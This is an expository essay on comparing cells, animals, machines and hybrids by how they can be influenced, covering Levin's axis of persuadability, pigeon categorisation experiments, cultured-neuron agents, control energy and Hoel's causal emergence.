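# How very different systems can be compared by what influences them and what they can do

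## Why compare cells, animals and machines on a common scale?

Diverse intelligence is the study of problem-solving in systems of any composition or origin, including single cells, tissues, animals, machines, and hybrids of living and engineered parts. Its researchers look for ways to compare these systems even when they share no ancestor or material. Their motive is partly theoretical, since a comparison that works across materials might separate the general features of intelligence from those specific to brains. It is also practical, because anyone who wants to change a system's behaviour has to choose a method. Rewards can change what a dog does, but changing what a clock does requires altering its mechanism.

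That choice is hard when the system is new. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) describes a robot from the Australian company Cortical Labs. Lab-grown neurons on a chip fitted with electrodes direct the robot towards a target on a simple map. An engineer could treat these neurons as an unfamiliar electronic component and chart how they respond to each kind of pulse, or treat them as a learner and train them. Johnson Zhou, a research software engineer at the company, told Nield that growing the cells is less difficult than finding reliable ways to communicate with and train them.

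Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues did both in a related experiment in a simulated environment, reported in *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026). An agent moved about a six-by-six grid in search of food. Its sensor gave one of three readings, depending on whether the smell of food was strongest ahead, to the left, or to the right or behind, and a computer turned the reading into electrical pulses of a given frequency. Three regions of the culture represented moving forward, turning left and turning right, and the region most active relative to its resting level decided the move. After a rewarded move the cells received regular bursts of stimulation, and after any other move they received random pulses. Brett Kagan, the company's co-founder, gave the reasoning in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. He said that cells learn to avoid signals they cannot predict, so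 unpredictable stimulation can serve as punishment and predictable stimulation as reward.

The team screened 1,296 combinations of stimulation settings, shortlisted 64, and found 12 that gave consistent learning. The work took 26 cultures and about 4,000 hours. The match between sensor reading and chosen move improved over five episodes under the best settings and declined under the worst. Culture medium without neurons showed almost no trend, so the electronics alone do not explain the learning. Someone who had tested these cultures only under a poor setting could easily have concluded that they could not learn the task.

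### What ancestry, anatomy and familiar tests leave open

A biologist who meets an unfamiliar animal usually starts from its relatives, but the robot dog has none. Its cells descend from a human donor, yet no lineage of such robots exists, and natural selection never adapted the cells to this body. The biologist Michael Levin (2022) argued in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* that engineered beings have no informative position on the tree of life and that their genes are a poor guide to what they can do. One of his examples is a frog tadpole that experimenters produced with no eyes in its head and a single eye on its tail. Such tadpoles can still learn visual tasks, although they have normal frog genes and no ancestor built that way. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025) point out in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* that a family tree still helps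 researchers tell whether two species inherited a capacity from a common ancestor or evolved it separately.

Anatomy is also an unreliable guide to what a system can do. The slime mould *Physarum* is a single cell without neurons, yet Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, cites experiments in which repeated exposure led it to cross noxious chemicals to reach a reward. He also cites work on planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. When the tail of a trained worm grows a new head, the resulting animal shows recall of the training. Knowing that a system has neurons also doesn't tell an investigator what it will do with them. *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which cultured neurons drove a two-wheeled robot around an arena. The experimenters picked two input neurons and twenty output neurons at random, so chance, rather than brain anatomy,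 determined which cells controlled the left wheel.

Most behavioural tests suit only one kind of subject. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* gives octopuses and dogs as an example of animals that are hard to compare, because they live in such different surroundings and behave so differently. Human observers are also limited. Levin writes that people readily notice intelligence in medium-sized objects that move at medium speeds through ordinary space. He imagines a human with a kind of tongue facing inwards to the bloodstream, who would notice the liver and kidneys solving problems all day. This thought experiment cannot establish that a liver is intelligent, but it gives a reason not to put much weight on the fact that nobody had noticed intelligence there.

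### Basal cognition and diverse intelligence

Much of the evidence in this area comes from research on brainless organisms. *Basal cognition* is the study of simple forms of sensing, memory and decision in organisms and tissues without brains. *Reframing cognition* (2021), the introduction to a two-part journal issue, set out the approach under that name. Its toolkit of capacities includes perception, memory, learning, decision-making, communication and valence (the treatment of things as good or bad), and researchers can study each largely on its own. The case for studying organisms without brains is evolutionary. Organisms without nervous systems also live in a changing and dangerous world, as *Thoughts from the forest floor* observes, and stand to gain just as much from detecting and storing information about it.

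Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims contrast this programme with what they call definition-first approaches, in which philosophers propose a criterion for cognition and then sort organisms by it. Philosophers have proposed more and more such criteria without agreeing on one. Basal cognition researchers instead ask how far back along the tree of life they can find processes that resemble, or gave rise to, those that cognitive science already studies. Sceptics reply that "learning" in a slime mould may resemble learning in a rat only on the surface. Another objection is that fitting the same feedback equations to a bacterium and an animal does not show how the two behaviours are related by descent or in concept. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims answer with a parallel from evolutionary developmental biology, which flourished although biologists never agreed on a definition of "development". The parallel is a good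 reply to anyone who demands a definition before the experiments begin. It does less to answer the worry about surface resemblance, for which researchers need evidence about each supposed instance of learning.

Diverse intelligence is broader than basal cognition because it includes artificial systems and hybrids as well as organisms. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *TWCF launches three global diverse intelligences hubs* dates the foundation's programme in the area to 2016 and announces almost 2.8 million dollars for centres at Princeton, St Andrews and Macquarie universities. Common descent can justify comparing a bacterium with a mouse, as basal cognition does, but it can't justify comparing a mouse with a robot. Levin's framework, TAME (Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere), is an attempt to find other grounds for such comparisons.

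### The three commitments of TAME

TAME starts from the view that cognitive capacities come in degrees. Levin argues for this partly from evolution and development, since it is implausible that parents without any true cognition once had offspring with it, or that an embryo acquires preferences at a single instant. His more distinctive argument uses hybrids. Engineers can in principle build a series of mixtures between any system that supposedly has real cognition and any that supposedly has none, such as a human and a robot. Near one end is a human brain that drives an assistive device (95% human, 5% robotics), and near the other is a robot with some cultured human brain cells (5% human, 95% robotics). Anyone who believes in a sharp boundary should be able to say where in the series it falls, and no percentage looks defensible. Levin concludes that there is no such line, though he also makes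 the weaker claim that nobody has yet proposed a convincing one.

The argument supports only the weaker claim. Even when the ingredients change smoothly across a series, what the mixtures do can change abruptly. Random networks are a mathematical example. Suppose that someone adds connections one at a time, at random, between the cells of a very large network. While the cells average fewer than one connection each, the network consists of small separate clusters. Soon after the average passes one, a single cluster contains a sizeable share of all the cells, and signals can travel across it. This new capacity appears over a narrow stretch of the series, although each step adds only one connection. Experiments must determine whether cognition has thresholds of this kind. Levin accepts that major differences exist between minds and writes of "great transitions" in capacity, but he denies that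 anyone has shown them to be all-or-nothing, or rapid on the timescale of an individual's life.

The percentages also do not show how much each component contributes to a hybrid's behaviour. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, examined a demonstration in which living neurons appeared to play a 1993 video game. Sean Cole, an independent researcher who documented the system, warned that its conventional software tended to take over the decisions and bypass the cells, and he built in switches that let others test whether the neurons contributed anything. A hybrid can therefore contain plenty of living tissue even though its software produces the behaviour. The cell-free control that Zhou and colleagues ran addresses this possibility, which a count of cells would not have done.

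TAME also does not privilege any material or origin. Many of the molecular components of brains are older than neurons, and Levin describes evolution as a short-sighted search that modifies cells under pressures mostly unrelated to complex thought. If such a process could produce minds, he sees no reason why deliberate engineering could not. His argument concerns what is possible and does not support the claim that a particular machine already has a given capacity.

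The framework's remaining commitment is that experiment decides where a system belongs. The investigator tries several ways of modelling and influencing a system and sees which gives the most efficient prediction and control. A theory of what a thermos flask knows does not improve on thermodynamics, so Levin attributes no knowledge to the flask. Newton's laws will not predict which way a live mouse at the top of a hill runs, but a model of its aims may. In a later essay, *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin treats every label for a system, including "machine", as a proposal about which tools to use on it. Ordering systems by the tools that work best on them gives what he calls the axis of persuadability.

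### Dennett's three stances

Levin presents this commitment as a variant of an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* is to work from its material state and the laws of physics. The *design stance* is to assume that it will function as designed, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do without opening it. The *intentional stance* is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and to expect it to do whatever would serve those desires if the beliefs were true. Dennett's standard illustration was a chess computer. Predicting its moves from the currents in its circuits is hopeless in practice, and predicting them from its program is laborious, but a player can anticipate many of them by assuming that the machine wants to win and can see the board.

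Dennett's strategies are mainly for predicting what a system will do, while TAME gives equal weight to controlling it. Both make a system's classification depend partly on the observer. Two laboratories with different instruments could reasonably place the same neural culture at different points on the scale. Levin accepts this and treats every placement as an estimate that later experiments may revise.

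### Goals, setpoints and feedback

Talk of what a system "wants" needs a definition that does not assume a mind, and the literature takes one from control engineering. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, use the household thermostat. The device stores a target temperature, its *setpoint*, and measures the temperature of the room. The difference between the two is the error:

error = setpoint − measured temperature

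If a thermostat's setpoint is 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the error is 3 degrees and the heating comes on. As the room warms, the error shrinks to zero and the heating goes off. If someone then opens a window, the error returns and the heating comes back on. This is *feedback*, in which each action changes the measurement that governs the next action. A *goal* here means a state that a system works to reach or keep despite disturbance, and does not imply conscious purpose. Living cells use similar loops, for instance to keep their acidity steady.

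A ball in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push, but few people would say it has a goal. Unlike a thermostat, the bowl stores no target, and nothing in it represents the lowest point or measures how far the ball is from it. To make the ball settle elsewhere, someone would have to reshape the bowl, whereas they could change a thermostat's target by turning a dial, without rewiring it.

Levin and Resnik also offer a looser test, on which a system has a goal if the tools of control theory or behavioural science let us predict and control it well. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, separate two questions that this test treats as one: whether something is a candidate for having goals at all, and whether explaining it in terms of goals is useful. They note that such explanations can be shorter than a step-by-step account and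 can suggest hypotheses, but risk leaving things out. Separating the questions seems safer, since a description can be convenient for reasons that have more to do with the person using it than with the system.

Having a goal is an easy criterion to meet. To grade the systems that meet it, Levin and Resnik draw on the psychologist William James, who in 1890 compared iron filings with Romeo. A magnet pulls the filings straight towards it, and if someone puts a card in between, they press against the card and stay there. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs over it or finds another way to reach her. James offered this pursuit of a fixed end by varying means as a mark of mentality in general. Levin and Resnik define intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means, and add that it comes in degrees. Their definition doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so it can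 apply to cells. In one of their examples, the cells that form a newt's kidney tubule can build it either by communicating with one another or by bending their internal skeletons.

The thermostat fits this definition awkwardly. Levin and Resnik grant it minimal intelligence because it has persistence (it keeps correcting) and plasticity (it can start from different temperatures and accept a new setpoint), while granite has neither. But a thermostat connected only to a heater has just one way to reach its goal, so by James's standard it looks closer to the filings than to Romeo. The bottom of the scale therefore depends on which of the two criteria an investigator applies. Other proposals grade the goals themselves. Levin's cognitive light cone, for example, is the extent in space and time of the largest goals a system can pursue.

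All of these definitions concern what a system does. Levin and Resnik say that they are not addressing why physical processes should give rise to experience, and that they do not believe all matter has some degree of mind. We would need a separate argument to conclude anything about a system's consciousness or moral status from its high placement on the scale. Such a scale also need not be a ladder of evolutionary progress with humans at the top, like the old *scala naturae*. Levin stresses that evolution can move in any direction among the possible capacities, and Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims want researchers to study how particular lineages lose cognitive capacities as well as how they gain them.

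## What does the scale of persuadability rank?

Levin uses "persuadability" to mean the kind of tool that best changes a system's behaviour in the way someone intends. This is much broader than the everyday meaning, since even taking a spanner to a clock counts as persuading it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, he traced the word to his work in regenerative medicine, where the problem is to get cells to do something they are not doing. A doctor who wants a patient to regrow a limb might try to direct every molecular event, manage the cells through the factors that guide stem cells, or find a single high-level prompt that starts the cells building a limb. Levin said that only experiments can show which of these is possible. He likes the term because using it requires people to say which tool they would use on a system, and everyone can then see how well it works.

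### The four waypoints

The figure in Levin's 2022 paper marks four points along the axis: a mechanical clock, a simple homeostatic circuit (a feedback loop that holds some quantity steady), an animal, and a human being. He calls them representative waypoints, so other systems can fall between them.

Nobody can reward a clock or argue with it, so changing what it does means altering its parts. Suppose a grandfather clock loses one minute a day. The time a pendulum takes to swing depends on the square root of its length, so the owner has to shorten it by twice the fractional error, which is 2 × 1/1,440, or about 0.14%. That is 1.4 millimetres on a one-metre pendulum. The owner has to know that the pendulum sets the pace, and which way and how far to move the weight on it. The clock has no access to the correct time, so it would keep running slow without the repair.

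Someone influences a homeostatic circuit by changing its setpoint and leaving the rest to feedback. Suppose a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. Holding it at 22 °C takes 1,700 watts when it is 5 °C outside and 2,200 watts when it is 0 °C. Someone working the heater by hand would need those figures or would have to watch a thermometer all night, but someone with a thermostat only needs to know how to read and change the stored target. A device belongs in this class only if it works to undo disturbances, as a thermostat does. A clock has a knob that moves its hands, but it doesn't qualify, because if a child pushes the hands ten minutes forward, they stay ten minutes fast.

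Training an animal requires even less access to its internal workings. A trainer doesn't need to know where a dog's brain stores its goals or how experience changes them, because the dog changes them itself in response to rewards and punishments. In *Ensoul*, Roachford (2023) gives the example of a dog that fetches a beer from the fridge. Its owner could in principle try to control each muscle, or stimulate the dog's neurons through a brain implant, but using treats is much simpler. The owner still needs to know what the dog likes and which signals it can detect.

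People are at the far end of the scale, where others can influence them by giving reasons. Levin distinguishes being persuaded by an argument from being triggered by a signal. A dog may sit when it hears "sit" because that sound has led to food before. A driver who hears that the bridge ahead has collapsed can work out from that one fact that she needs another road, will arrive late and should ring her host. Arguments can also change what a person values. Levin points out that this openness is also a risk, since a sceptical or existential argument can leave someone depressed or even suicidal, although the words carry almost no energy.

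Someone who tries to influence a system at this end of the scale can also be influenced by it. Levin said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a molecular biologist is usually much the same person after an experiment as before, but that anyone who deals with a highly capable being should be willing to be persuaded in turn.

The central claim about the scale is that more persuadable systems take less effort and mechanistic knowledge to influence because they do more of the work themselves. A clock repairer has to diagnose the fault, calculate the correction and carry it out. A thermostat's owner chooses a temperature, and the device measures and adjusts the room's temperature to match. A trainer chooses which behaviour to reward, and the animal learns what earns the reward.

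Levin's caption describes what the influencer must know for the clock, the circuit and the animal, but not for the human. Someone can persuade another person without knowing any neuroscience, but they need a shared language and some idea of what that person believes and cares about. A barrister may spend weeks preparing to persuade a jury. The claim is therefore more likely to hold for mechanistic knowledge than for knowledge of every kind. Testing it for effort would also require units, which the figure doesn't give.

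### Training a pigeon or controlling its neurons

Levin illustrates how much work training saves with the task of getting a pigeon to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts. Training the bird takes a screen and some grain. An engineer who worked from the neurons upwards would have to read the visual signals in the bird's brain, use them to classify each video, and then drive other neurons so that the bird walked to a button and pressed it. The engineer would have to build something that recognises dancing just to classify the videos. Levin wrote in 2022 that this might become possible someday, but not in our lifetimes.

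*Discrimination of Complex Human Behavior by Pigeons (Columba livia) and Humans* (Qadri, Sayde and Cook, 2014) reports this experiment with nine pigeons. The birds watched a computer-generated human figure perform sequences taken from recordings of dancers and martial artists. Each presentation lasted 20 seconds, and the camera's distance, height and angle varied. Some birds received grain at unpredictable moments for pecking at dance, and the others for pecking at martial arts. Each peck at the unrewarded category added half a second to a period of darkness afterwards. In half the trials the birds saw a single still frame instead of a video.

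The four pigeons that had already learned to sort videos of moving animals all showed clear evidence of learning the new task by the third session. Each session had 96 trials, so this took at most 288 trials, or 96 minutes of looking at the screen. These birds also did better than chance on sequences they had never seen, so they had not simply memorised particular videos. Moving images produced better discrimination than still ones. The five birds without the earlier training also learned the task, but more slowly.

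The trainers never had to specify what distinguishes a dance from a fight. Each pigeon found features that worked, linked them to food and applied them to new examples. The monitor and the lighting did matter, because pigeons may see a video as flickering shapes rather than smooth movement. Levin remarks that people have trained animals for millennia without knowing how brains work. Trainers don't need to understand the neurons, but they do have to know what the animal can perceive and what it wants.

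Much the same method also works for very different tasks. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* lists pigeons that learned to tell cubist from impressionist paintings, natural from man-made structures in aerial photographs, and benign from malignant breast tissue. A trainer can use grain as the reward for each task and change the pictures, while an engineer controlling the neurons would need a new classifier each time.

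Leaving the work to the animal also means giving up some control over how it does the work. Orr, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, trained four pigeons to sort ultrasound videos of normal and abnormal hearts. Software had coloured the heart's main pumping chamber red to make its movement easier to see. The birds learned the task, but when the researchers removed the colour, they could no longer reliably sort even the videos they already knew. Fading the colour gradually did not solve the problem. People who had learned with the coloured videos coped well without the colour. The researchers had rewarded the pigeons for correct answers, whichever features they used, and the birds had evidently found a solution that depended on the colour, which a cardiologist would not want.

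### Why the scale ranks the most efficient tool

Every system in Levin's figure responds to physical force. A surgeon can operate on a person, and a kidnapper can carry one away. If the scale recorded every tool that worked, rewiring would apply to everything and tell us nothing about the differences. Levin therefore ranks systems by the tool with the best return, which he describes as a ratio:

return on a method = prediction and control gained ÷ effort and knowledge put in

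People are at the far end of the axis, which means that giving them reasons often achieves more for the same effort than using force, though force is still possible. Levin and Resnik similarly write that language may be preferable to brute force for an agent that understands it, but has little point for one that does not.

The pigeon experiment shows how inefficient a poorly chosen tool can be with people. Qadri and colleagues also tested 60 human participants, giving them minimal instructions and a green or red signal for correct or incorrect choices to make their experience similar to the birds'. After a session of about an hour, 19 had still not learned the task, and most of these had been attending to irrelevant cues such as the position of the head. Feedback alone worked for the majority. The researchers did not test a group with full instructions, but telling people to separate the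 dancing from the fighting would surely have helped most of them within seconds.

Investigators who place a system too high on the scale end up attributing hopes and dreams to things like thermostats, which improves neither prediction nor control. If they place it too low, they end up in hopeless micromanagement, as with the pigeon's neurons. Scientists have traditionally worried more about the first error. Under Morgan's Canon, a rule from nineteenth-century animal psychology, they should not credit an animal with a higher mental capacity when a lower one would explain what it does. Levin and Resnik reject any built-in preference for low or high placements. Levin argues that placing systems too low means missing major opportunities, for instance in regenerative medicine. Placing them too high may only waste time, as when someone tries to train a clock, but a patient could die if someone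 tried to reason with an infected wound instead of treating it.

The thermos flask shows how the ratio can rule out a mental description. A flask keeps coffee hot and iced tea cold because its insulation slows the flow of heat in both directions. Suppose its contents close 5% of the gap between their temperature and the room's in an hour. In a room at 20 °C, coffee at 90 °C cools to 86.5 °C, and tea at 5 °C warms to 5.75 °C. A single property of the flask predicts both results. Saying that the flask knows which drink it holds would not change either prediction or help anyone build a better flask.

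Attributing a goal to a thermostat helps with prediction, because anyone who knows the target temperature can anticipate how the heating will respond without knowing the wiring. A thermos, by contrast, does nothing to compensate when someone takes off the lid.

### Dependence on the intended change

The best tool for a system depends on what someone wants to change about it, so one human being can sit at all four waypoints. In his essay on living things and machines, Levin advises against hiring an orthopaedic surgeon who does not see the body as a mechanical machine, or a psychotherapist who does, yet both may treat the same patient. A broken leg needs physical repair, so for that purpose the patient belongs with the clock. A fever is more like the thermostat, because the body maintains a raised temperature. A cold bath makes the patient shiver, which generates heat, whereas paracetamol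 lowers the target. Fear of spiders often persists in people who fully accept that the spider is harmless, and training through gradual exposure tends to work better than argument. The same person might give up smoking after reading about lung cancer.

Roachford recommends defining the axis separately for each goal. In his example of baking cookies, a typical computer would be very hard to persuade, since someone would have to take it apart and perhaps rebuild it as a small baking robot. A working chef would need only an order and perhaps some money. The ranking reverses if the goal is to multiply two twenty-digit numbers. Someone could get the computer to do this by typing one line, while the chef would need a pencil, a lot of patience and probably more money.

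Any claim that one system is more persuadable than another overall depends on which intended changes are included and how much weight each gets when the results are combined. Levin's figure involves no such selection or weighting. It places each system by the most sophisticated kind of influence the system typically responds to, which is reasonable for an illustration but hides the variation within each system.

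### Dependence on the observer

A system's place also depends on who is trying to influence it. Levin and Resnik say that success along the axis depends on the observer's skill in choosing and using the right tools. A visitor who does not recognise a thermostat's dial may have to open the casing, while the owner can just turn it. But if engineers one day built a cheap and precise interface to a pigeon's neurons, direct control might become the most efficient way to change some of its behaviour. The pigeon would then move towards the clock's end of the axis, even though the pigeon itself was the same.

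For this reason, failed attempts are harder to interpret than successful ones. If a pigeon learns to sort videos, we know that training can work, but if it doesn't, the cause may be the bird, the reward or a screen that flickers to a pigeon's eyes. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, cultured neurons learned consistently under only a few of the stimulation settings tested. Levin suspects that biologists have similarly underestimated gene regulatory networks by assuming that only rewiring them could change what they do.

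On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Levin goes further and says that seeing a mind requires using a mind, because instruments such as voltmeters and rulers reveal only mechanisms. The pigeon experiments give some reason to doubt this. A touchscreen counted the pecks, a hopper delivered the grain, and the evidence of learning was a difference in pecking rates. Simple instruments can therefore detect learning when used in the right experiment, though Levin is right in the weaker sense that people had to design that experiment.

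A system's placement on the scale depends on the observer, but it can still be tested. Once two investigators agree on the intended change and the tools available, they can test which tool achieves more for the effort, and either investigator may turn out to be wrong. Bongard and Levin (2023) take a similar view of computers in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*. They hold that something is a computer in a given context to the extent that treating it as one helps an observer predict and control it better than rival descriptions do.

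Bourrat and Barron offer a test that depends less on anyone's skill at influencing things. To decide whether a living thing is a candidate for having goals, they imagine moving it to a random place within its normal environment and ask whether it could keep itself going. A free-living cell usually could, but an organ usually could not, because a surgeon would have to reconnect it to the rest of the body. An organ might fail this test even if it responds well to a change of setpoint. The investigator still has to choose what counts as the normal environment.

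### An order or a list of methods?

Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, describes the axis as a spectrum of how much effort it takes to induce a particular behaviour, from full low-level control to high-level instruction. On this reading, the axis is a quantity, and the four waypoints are examples of high and low values. Levin defines the axis by the kind of tool, and kinds of tool need not have any order. His essay on living things and machines adds teaching, psychoanalysis and love to the methods, but gives no rule for whether love belongs before or after argument.

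The two readings can give different rankings. Many pendulum clocks have a small nut below the weight, and an owner who knows which way to turn it can correct the clock in seconds without knowing any physics. Even the experienced pigeons in Qadri and colleagues' experiment needed up to three training sessions, so a ranking by effort alone would put the clock above the pigeon. That comparison is unfair, because the clockmaker did most of the work in advance by providing the nut, and because adjusting a clock's speed is a different task from sorting videos. Effort can therefore be used to rank different systems only if the intended change is the same and someone decides how to count earlier work.

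A better case for an order comes from asking which tools work at all on each system.

| System | Physical alteration | Setpoint change | Training | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pigeon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human being | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each system responds to every tool that works on the system before it on the scale, plus one more. Social scientists call such a pattern a cumulative scale, or Guttman scale. The pattern can be tested, because it implies that any system that responds to training also has a setpoint that someone can change. The scale doesn't measure the distances between systems, so the step from thermostat to pigeon may be much larger than the step from clock to thermostat.

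The pattern makes sense in animals because newer kinds of control depend on older ones. Orr and colleagues kept their pigeons at 85% of their free-feeding weight. Hunger is part of the feedback system that regulates an animal's energy supply, and food works as a reward largely because the animal is short of it. The trainers therefore relied on this feedback system to teach the birds a new behaviour. Human argument similarly depends on learning, since people have to learn a language before anyone can reason with them in it.

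Engineered systems can break the pattern. An email spam filter learns from the messages that its users mark as junk, but it need not hold any quantity steady against disturbance. Users influence it by giving it examples, not by resetting a target, even if zero errors could be called its setpoint. Its row in the table would read yes, no, yes, no. Animal learning evolved on top of feedback systems that keep the body alive, but an engineer can build learning into a device without them. The order therefore fits the four systems in Levin's figure, and probably most animals. With a new machine or hybrid, success with one kind of tool does not guarantee that the tools below it will work, so an investigator has to try each one.

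## How could effort and mechanistic knowledge be measured?

To find out which tool works most efficiently on a system, an investigator has to compare how much effort each tool takes. The literature on the axis of persuadability has not settled on a unit for this effort. Roachford comes closest to suggesting one, by describing what the influencer expends as information and energy. Information is measured in bits and energy in joules, but a task can take a lot of one and very little of the other. Carrying a piano upstairs takes a lot of energy and few instructions. Opening a lock with a million combinations takes almost no energy, but specifying the right combination takes about 20 bits. A single scale would need a rule for converting bits to joules, and it isn't obvious what that rule could be.

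### The ratio of effort to result

Levin and Resnik use much the same ratio as Levin, with information and effort as the inputs, and treat it as a reliable sign of whether an experimenter has found the best level at which to work on a complex system. In one of their examples, a frog's leg regrew over a year and a half after a 24-hour treatment. That is about 550 hours of growth for each hour of treatment, and the experimenters did not have to direct the cells while the leg grew.

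The ratio works well for comparing two ways of regrowing the same leg. It is harder to apply across different systems, partly because Levin and Resnik do not specify whether the effort includes discovering the method. If a laboratory used the settings from Zhou and colleagues' 4,000-hour search to train ten more cultures of neurons, the search would add 400 hours to the cost of each, but with a thousand cultures it would add only four. In general:

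average cost per use = (cost of discovery ÷ number of uses) + cost of each use

The ratio also depends on when the result is assessed. A month after the treatment, the frog still had most of its leg to grow, so assessing it then would have given a much worse ratio. Other results look good at first and then fade, as when an animal forgets its training.

Like the choice of tool, the ratio depends on the intended change. The return is highest when the system was already disposed to change in that way. For example, a boulder balanced at the top of a hill needs only a small push to reach the bottom.

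### Minimum control energy

Engineers have a standard way to calculate the least effort that a change requires. Linear control theory deals with systems that respond in proportion to the pushes they receive. In the simplest example, a single quantity x drifts back to zero when nobody interferes:

dx/dt = −ax + u

Here x might be the temperature of a room relative to the air outside, and u is the push that someone applies at each moment. The number a is the strength of the restoring force, so a larger a brings x back to zero faster. The *control energy* is the total of u² over the period. This conventional measure of effort usually differs from the physical energy in joules.

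Suppose someone wants to move x from 0 to 1 by time T. By the deadline, a push made at time t has faded by a factor of e^(−a(T−t)), so early pushes are partly wasted. The cheapest plan makes each push proportional to the fraction of it that will survive, and it costs:

minimum control energy = 2a ÷ (1 − e^(−2aT))

The table below gives this effort for three systems, with a short and a long deadline. In the last column, the influencer instead turns a dial to set a target s, and the system moves towards s rather than zero. The equation becomes dx/dt = −a(x − s), and the effort is the total of s² over the period.

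| Restoring strength (a) | Pushing, T = 1 | Pushing, T = 10 | Turning a dial, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.23 | 110 |
| 1 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 6.01 | 6.00 | 0.67 |

When the influencer pushes directly, a weaker restoring force always makes the system easier to move. With the long deadline, the system with the weakest force takes about a twenty-sixth as much effort to move as the one with the strongest. This doesn't make it any cleverer, just as a door on a loose hinge has no extra abilities even though it is easier to push open than a door with a strong spring.

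When the influencer turns a dial, the order reverses. A strong restoring force makes a system hard to push, but if someone can change the system's target, the same force moves the system to the new target and keeps it there. Someone who pushes has to go on pushing. Levin sees this advantage in changing setpoints, and here it can be calculated. The reversal also shows that control energy depends on the means of control as well as on the system. The two kinds of control measure effort in different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

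The calculation covers effort but not mechanistic knowledge, because it assumes that the influencer already knows a. Suppose she plans the push that takes the least effort for a = 1 and T = 1, but the real value of a is 0.5. The system will end at about 1.20 instead of 1. She could correct the error by watching x and adjusting the push, but the formula doesn't include the effort of watching x or finding out a. The formula is also little help towards the high end of the axis, since nobody has an equation like this for a pigeon learning to recognise dancing.

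### Effective information

One way to approach mechanistic knowledge is to ask how much detail a useful description needs. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, compared detailed and simplified descriptions of the same system by their *effective information*. To find it, an experimenter puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information is the average number of bits that the starting state reveals about the next one:

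effective information = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty that remains when the experimenter knows the starting state

If n outcomes are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits.

Hoel's main example has eight states, which we can picture as the positions of a marble in a tray. A wall separates seven hollows on the left from one on the right. Each time someone shakes the tray, a marble on the left is equally likely to land in any of the seven hollows there, while a marble on the right stays where it is.

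If the marble starts in each hollow equally often, it is also equally likely to end in each of them, so the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Knowing the starting hollow removes all of this uncertainty if the marble is on the right, but leaves log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits if it is on the left. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so the effective information is 3 − 2.46 ≈ 0.54 bits. (Hoel's paper gives 0.55.)

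A simpler description has only two states, left and right. The marble never changes sides, so its starting side determines its final side. If it starts on each side equally often, the effective information is 1 bit, which is higher than for the detailed description. Hoel calls this kind of gain *causal emergence*.

Hoel and Levin (2020), in *Emergence of informative higher scales in biological systems*, applied the method to models of gene regulatory networks, in which genes and other molecules switch one another up or down. One model covered part of early heart development in mice. Its five components could each be on or off, giving 32 possible states. Grouping some of these reduced the number to 18 and raised the effective information from 2.78 to 2.9 bits. The grouping also revealed that when a particular external signal was on, the activity of one gene determined which of two paths the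 network took, so an experimenter could ignore the other components. In a yeast model, grouping reduced 1,764 states to 596. Hoel and Levin left it to later work to show that interventions at the higher level are more reliable in practice.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, objected that the gain comes from changing the starting conditions between the two calculations. In the detailed calculation, the marble starts in each hollow equally often, so it starts on the left seven times out of eight, but in the two-state calculation it starts there half the time. If both calculations use the same starting conditions, the two descriptions give the same result, which is 0.54 bits when the marble starts on the left seven times out of eight and 1 bit when it starts there half the time. Anyone who knows which hollow the marble is in can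 work out which side it is on, so with the same starting conditions the detailed description can never be less informative.

Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that matching the starting conditions would make it impossible to study large-scale causes in their own right. An experimenter testing how a light switch affects a bulb would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of atomic arrangements that make up each position. In practice, experimenters try both positions equally often. Hoel accepted that nobody has proved that effective information is the only correct measure.

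Aaronson is right about what someone with complete knowledge of a system could predict, and Hoel is right that experimenters learn about a system by using the controls they have. The available controls matter more for persuadability, but a score that depends on them partly describes whoever is trying to influence the system.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, point out that the highest-scoring description can lump together states with different effects. They compare this with total cholesterol, which combines two components. If one harms the heart and the other protects it, the effect of raising the total depends on the mixture. In one of their examples, merging two states with clearly different effects raises the effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, which is enough for Hoel's method to select the merged version. The highest-scoring grouping can also depend on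 how often the system is measured. In another example, the method merges two of three states if the experimenter records every step, but keeps all three separate if she records every second step. Two laboratories that measure the same system at different rates could therefore settle on different descriptions of it.

Later versions of the theory address some of these problems. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes work that allows a simplified description only if its states also predict the detailed states to a set accuracy. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), Comolatti and Hoel examined a dozen measures of causation from fields including philosophy, psychology and genetics, and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel accepts that the original theory's dependence on equally frequent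 starting states was a weakness. He now builds on sufficiency (how reliably a cause produces its effect) and necessity (how unlikely the effect is without that cause).

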